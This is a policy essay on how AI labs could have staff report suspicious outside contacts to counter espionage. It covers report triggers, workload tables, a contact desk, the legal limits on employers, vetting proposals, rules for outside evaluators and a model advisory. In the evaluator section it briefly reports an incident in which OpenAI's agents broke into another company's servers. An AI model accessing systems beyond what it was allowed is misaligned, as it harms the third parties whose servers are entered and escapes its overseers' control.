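DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives call the assistance "often one-sided". The complaint is plausible, since even the mandatory rules for contractors don't require DCSA to tell a company what happened to its report. A lab that reports many odd messages to the government and hears nothing back will find it hard to persuade its staff to keep reporting them.

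The government may also have lost a team that prosecuted technology theft. In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), IANS's summary of the Times investigation, also quotes a White House official, who said the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. The official, as quoted, did not confirm or deny that the strike force had closed.

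Six sources provide reasonably good evidence that it did, but prosecutors can still bring the same cases without it. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, and the FBI arrested Alfozan in October. A memorandum of 13 October also created a Justice Department task force that brings together the FBI and the department's national security lawyers. Its main target is people who misuse advanced AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, though the attorney general said it would also help keep critical AI technology away from bad actors. Whether that includes theft from labs will depend on which cases the task force chooses.

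## How could contact reporting be designed for an AI lab?

A lab can write a duty to report suspicious approaches into its employment contracts or security policy, so it doesn't need a new law. It is harder to get staff to report embarrassing conversations without making them afraid to answer honest strangers. The examples below use an invented lab in San Francisco with 3,000 staff, each of whom receives 20 foreign-linked messages a year.

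### Who reports, and about what

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting every job at a lab into five levels by its access to the most sensitive models and systems. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts. These people could reveal the most, but a recruiter may start with an assistant who knows which administrator to approach. If few messages need reporting, the lab can feasibly apply the rule to everyone, including its executives.

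Contractors such as Carla need a clause in their own contracts requiring them to report approaches too. The lab can't easily hold people to this after they leave, but it can use the exit interview to give them a number to call.

Deciding what staff should have to report is harder. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists "substantive contact" with any foreign national as reportable, even for staff without clearances. Few AI labs could work under that rule, given that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, according to a finding cited by Just Security.

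A better trigger is what the sender wants. Staff could report anyone they can't vouch for who does one of three things:

- offers to pay for information, advice or sample work
- asks for non-public information about the lab's work, systems or people
- asks to move the conversation to a private app

Salaries shouldn't count as payment, because if staff had to report job offers, the lab would learn who is thinking of leaving. A request to change apps is the weakest of the three signs.

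### How much work would it create?

Suppose each report takes ten minutes to write and read. Reporting all 60,000 foreign-linked messages would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of more than five full-time employees. If 2% of the messages met the narrower trigger, the 1,200 reports would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time.

| Assumptions | Reports a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
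| Staff report every foreign-linked message | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Narrow trigger, which 2% of messages meet | 1,200 | 200 |
| Narrow trigger, but 10% meet it | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Narrow trigger, but 50 messages per person | 3,000 | 500 |
| Narrow trigger, but 30 minutes per report | 1,200 | 600 |
| All three of these changes together | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Narrow trigger applied to 100 messages per person, foreign or not | 6,000 | 1,000 |

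The last row matters because an employee often can't tell whether a sender is foreign. Dropping the rule's limit to foreign senders would add 800 hours of work for this lab, which seems worthwhile.

These totals leave out investigations. If one report in 20 needed three hours of checking, the basic version of the narrow trigger would take another 180 hours. The share of messages that meet the trigger is the least certain figure, and it depends heavily on how the trigger is worded. A lab could measure this share by asking 100 volunteers to count their messages for a month.

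The narrow trigger also misses some hostile approaches. If one message in 200 is hostile, as assumed earlier, the lab's staff would receive 300 hostile messages a year. Suppose that 200 of them get no reply and go no further, and that 80 of the other 100 lead to a request that meets the trigger. If staff reported every request that met the trigger, hostile or not, one report in 15 would concern a hostile approach. If they reported 35%, as in MITRE's LinkedIn experiment, the lab would hear about 28 of the 300 hostile approaches.

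Missing the 200 ignored messages does little direct harm, though the lab loses early warning of a campaign. The 20 approaches that continue without meeting the trigger are more worrying. Google's engineer, for example, went to security over odd coincidences, which the trigger doesn't cover. A patient friend from the playground might ask for nothing for a year. The trigger would also miss false job applicants, because they write to the hiring team and ask only for a job.

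A lab can cover some of these cases by inviting staff to report anything else that bothers them. Requiring such reports would be unfair, because nobody can say how odd a coincidence has to be before staff must report it.

### Who reads the report?

A line manager knows the work and can judge whether a question was too specific, but also decides the employee's pay. The insider-risk team has the access logs and the experience, but it investigates staff. Employees would probably report more to a small contact desk that is independent of both, which would cost one or two salaries. A start-up could hire an outside firm to do this job.

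In a study separate from its work on underreporting, PERSEREC (2019) reviewed research on reporting and interviewed experts. It concluded that a system that is clear, trusted and easy to use may increase reporting. The experts wanted clearer policy, more training with realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report.

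Holding employees accountable can backfire when they come forward late. The lab should promise in writing that it won't discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report themselves, including saying too much to a stranger. The promise shouldn't cover an employee who knowingly sold secrets. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A written rule would let employees judge whether a mistake qualified before reporting it.

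The desk could also check senders for staff who haven't decided whether to reply. Hannah, who heard from the false consultancy in Lisbon, could send the desk the company's name without giving her own and get useful information about it in return. An employee who is quietly looking for another job could use the service too.

### Sorting reports and answering them

Under the basic assumptions, about five reports would arrive each working day. The officer first looks at what the sender asked for, then checks the sender's identity through a source the sender didn't supply. If a named investment fund wants an hour to discuss published research, the officer can close the report the same day. If the client is unnamed, the officer puts the report on a watch list, which only means looking for other reports about the same sender. The officer passes a report to investigators if someone sought secrets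 under a false identity, or if the employee may have given away something important.

The sender's name and nationality shouldn't affect any of these decisions. A second officer could reread a random sample of reports with those details removed and see whether the decisions change.

Everyone who reports should get an answer within two working days, even if it is only "closed" or "we're still looking". Feedback may have helped the employees who practised in MITRE's training trial. Too much detail could alert an employee who is working with the sender, so the desk should keep some answers short. It should also tell staff when a sender turns out to be genuine, because rumours about an honest recruiter could otherwise continue after the inquiry ends.

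### When to call the FBI, and what to keep

A threat, attempted blackmail, a suspected theft, or a false identity combined with a request for secrets is enough reason to call the FBI, but a foreign address or an unnamed client isn't. Someone in immediate danger should call the police first. A London office would contact the police or MI5 instead. Reports about staff with security clearances also have to follow the federal process, which goes through the lab's facility security officer.

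The best reason to call the government early is that it can check records a company can't. But an early call may put an honest sender's name in an intelligence file, and it may frighten Jun, who is in the country on a work visa. Because the lab's lawyers represent the lab, the lab should offer to pay for an independent lawyer for Jun before agents interview him.

Keeping reports for a long time helps the desk spot slow campaigns. The people behind the fake recruitment websites that the FBI seized had been building them for two and a half years. But the stored reports would also be useful to the foreign intelligence services the lab is worried about, if they stole them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and American officials blamed China.

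The lab could, for example, remove the employee's name from a closed report after 90 days but keep the sender's company name, web address and request for three years. It would keep reports that reach investigators until the case ended. A lawsuit could force the lab to keep other reports longer.

### Four ways to create the duty

| Scheme | Coverage | Candour | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
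| Advice only | Anyone who reads it, including former staff | Good for embarrassing contacts, but easy to ignore | Lowest | None |
| Duty in the employment contract | All employees, and contractors whose contracts repeat it | Good if the lab forgives honest mistakes | About 200 hours plus the desk, on the basic assumptions | Discipline, if the silence comes to light |
| Duty tied to government contracts or clearances | Cleared staff and government projects | Weaker, because an honest account can cost someone a clearance | High for the lab and the government | Loss of a clearance or contract |
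| Statutory duty on developers | Every developer above a legal threshold | Depends on whether the government wants names or totals | Modest for a large lab, plus a regulator | Fines for the company |

The employment contract is the best place to start. It reaches uncleared researchers like Tom, and the lab can change the trigger after a few months if it works badly. Its main weakness is that the lab can't see a message an employee has deleted. The penalty should therefore fall on people who lie when the desk asks them about a contact, not on those who miss a deadline by a week.

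Advice alone may suit a start-up that has no security officer. A reporting duty tied to security clearances makes sense for classified work, but extending it to the whole lab would bring in federal definitions under which someone who has been a permanent resident for 20 years is a foreign national.

A statute would give outsiders comparable figures across labs, which no single lab can provide. It could require developers to run a confidential reporting channel and tell a regulator how many approaches they confirmed, without requiring each engineer to report to the state. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) similarly suggests that developers tell regulators whether staff who think someone is targeting them have a confidential channel and, as far as employment and privacy law allow, how many people the insider-risk programme flagged. These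 details would go in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help a malicious insider.

Such a rule could build on existing regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers explain how they manage risks from using their own models internally, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. But SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A 20-person start-up with a training method that needs much less computing could fall below that threshold and still be worth spying on.

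### What the 2026 security proposals add

Two proposals from 2026 would make contact reporting part of a much larger system of checks on staff. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt government background checks for people in sensitive jobs at AI labs. Ordinary checks cover criminal records and past employment, while government checks cover finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and sometimes involve a polygraph. A lab could get full clearances for some staff or adopt single elements, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. The experts they consulted ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their ten most important priorities.

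The case for vetting is strongest for threats that contact reporting is least able to catch. Gekker and colleagues give the example of North Koreans who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs. A careful identity check might have stopped them, but their coworkers would have had no unusual approach to report.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and would have every employee, even at the lowest level, complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for US clearance applicants. The lab would rescreen employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Contact reporting and limits on second jobs begin at the third level. The fourth adds notice of travel and interviews with the employee and referees, and the fifth adds restrictions after the person leaves. An insider threat programme would bring together security, legal and personnel staff, who could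 suspend someone's access when warning signs appeared.

The document is a first draft. Its acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though neither necessarily endorses it. It says that private vetting has inherent limits and may not be enough without government help. It leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to the same standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring it describes.

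Asking everyone for the long form seems excessive. A lab would collect information about the debts and family ties of thousands of people who have no access to model weights, and then have to guard it from spies. The tiered vetting that Just Security recommends would avoid most of this. Vetting can also drive people away, and Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules could slow research and make a lab less attractive to top talent.

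Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the measures in a more sensible order, which would give employees a safe way to complain before the lab started watching them closely. Security training and whistleblower protection come at the second of their five levels, and the insider threat programme comes at the third. The duty to report relationships is added only at the fourth, when the lab may also monitor messages and travel.

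All three documents rest on expert judgement rather than on trials showing that the measures prevent theft. A lab can adopt the narrow trigger and the contact desk without the long questionnaire, and should probably see how those two work before deciding whether to add the questionnaire.

### Where the law limits an employer

Federal law bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law limits when they can hire or fire based on citizenship. Security concerns justify only limited exceptions. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens. According to Just Security, even the arms export rules don't bar access based on nationality alone.

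A neutral trigger can still lead some staff to file more reports than others. If Jun receives 60 foreign-linked messages a year and Tom receives ten, and 2% of each person's messages meet the trigger, Jun will file six times as many reports. A manager who saw only the totals might think Jun was the greater risk. The lab should therefore never hold the number of reports against the person who filed them. It should also ask the same questions about a sender in Shenzhen as about one in Zurich.

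Privacy law limits what the desk can ask for. California generally forbids employers to demand access to an employee's personal social media, including private messages, unless the access is relevant to a misconduct investigation. The desk should therefore ask for a short description of the contact and let the employee decide whether to attach the messages. Employees in California can also ask a large company what information it holds about them, and the company must tell them how long it expects to keep that information. Offices in Europe face stricter rules on collecting more information than they need.

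Labour law protects most non-managers when they discuss pay and working conditions with each other, a union or a reporter. A duty to report every outsider who asks about the company could require staff to report a union organiser, so the policy should explicitly exempt these protected conversations.

The reporting policy should also exempt whistleblowing. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they disclose certain dangers to state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on how their concern is being handled. The contact desk can't be that channel, and nobody should have to tell the desk that they have spoken to a regulator. A spy could pose as a journalist to exploit these exemptions, but employees would still have to keep the lab's methods confidential.

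### Why outside evaluators need their own rules

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the inquiry began after a September article described the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. The company suspected the three of giving details of its designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear.

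OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers have described. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns. It has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The researchers deny the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. Korbak says managers told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR and gave him nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to the researchers' letter,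 described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't release, and the researchers may not know exactly what it thinks they did. Whoever is right, a general contact rule works badly for evaluation. Evaluators have to ask for non-public information and may prefer a private app because it is secure, and those are two of the three triggers. Employees would have to report their evaluators every week or risk discipline for cooperating with an audit.

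The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes the request and a Wall Street Journal report that an OpenAI research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI has since described a pilot in which staff from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

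Anthropic has published part of a clearer rule, under which employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", Hindustan Times reports. Researchers could still disagree about whether a detail counts as architecture or as a safety finding, so the lab needs someone who can answer such questions the same day.

A separate policy could name the approved evaluators and the people who speak for them, list what staff may share, and provide a channel that keeps a record of messages. A stranger who claims to work for METR but isn't on the list would still fall under the ordinary rule. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, matches kinds of access to their risks in a matrix and favours access that expires. If the lab thinks someone has broken the policy, it should state the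 alleged breach in writing and let that person respond before it decides.

### A model advisory

The notice below is for a lab whose employment contracts include the reporting duty. A lab that only wants to advise staff to report could change "tell" to "please tell" and drop the deadline.

> Most strangers who contact you about your work are who they say they are, and you're free to answer recruiters, accept invitations and discuss published research. **Tell the contact desk within five working days** if someone you can't vouch for, whatever their nationality, offers to pay you for information, advice or sample work (an ordinary job offer doesn't count), asks for anything we haven't published about our models, methods, security, plans or people, or wants to move to a private app before you've confirmed who they are. You can also tell us about anything else that worries you, such as a stranger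 who keeps turning up or asks you to keep the contact secret. **Before you reply,** ask who the client is, then find the organisation's number yourself and call it. We can check a name for you without knowing yours. **In your report,** say when the contact happened, who the person said they were, what they wanted and what you told them. A few sentences will do. Keep the messages, and don't investigate on your own. **If you've said too much,** tell us anyway. We won't discipline you for an honest mistake that you report, but this doesn't cover knowingly passing on secrets, and we can't make promises for prosecutors. We'll answer within two working days. The desk is separate from the team that investigates staff, but it must pass on evidence of a serious breach. We remove your name from closed reports after 90 days, unless the law requires us to keep it. **You don't have to report** contact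 with regulators, police, your lawyer or a union, or with journalists about safety or working conditions. Approved evaluators have their own policy. **If you're in danger,** call the police first. You may contact the FBI at any time. If you hold a clearance, also tell the facility security officer.

### How would the lab know whether it works?

The number of reports is a poor measure, for the same reasons that DCSA's totals are hard to interpret, and test messages would be better. If the lab sent each of its 3,000 staff one message a year, half suspicious and half harmless, it could measure the reporting rate for each kind to within about 2.5 percentage points. If staff reported at the same rates as MITRE's practised group, the tests would add nearly 1,100 reports and about 180 hours, almost doubling the basic load. Testing a third of the staff would add about 60 hours and still give a margin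 of error of four or five points.

| Measure | Source | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of suspicious and harmless tests | Test messages | Only the harmless rate rises |
| Reports in which someone admits saying too much | Contact desk | None in a year |
| Time to a first answer | Contact desk | More than two working days |
| Genuine invitations accepted | Voluntary staff survey, before and after | A clear fall |
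| Decisions that change when names are hidden | Second officer's sample | Any consistent pattern by origin |
| Staff who would report a mistake of their own | Anonymous survey | A fall after a dismissal or investigation |

The second row is included because some employees in a company of 3,000 will say too much. If nobody admits to it in a year, the more likely explanation is that people don't trust the desk.

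The lab should publish the results to its staff and decide in advance what would make it change the rule. For example, if requests to switch apps accounted for half of all reports in the first six months but led to no confirmed approaches, the lab could drop that trigger and check whether the desk missed anything.
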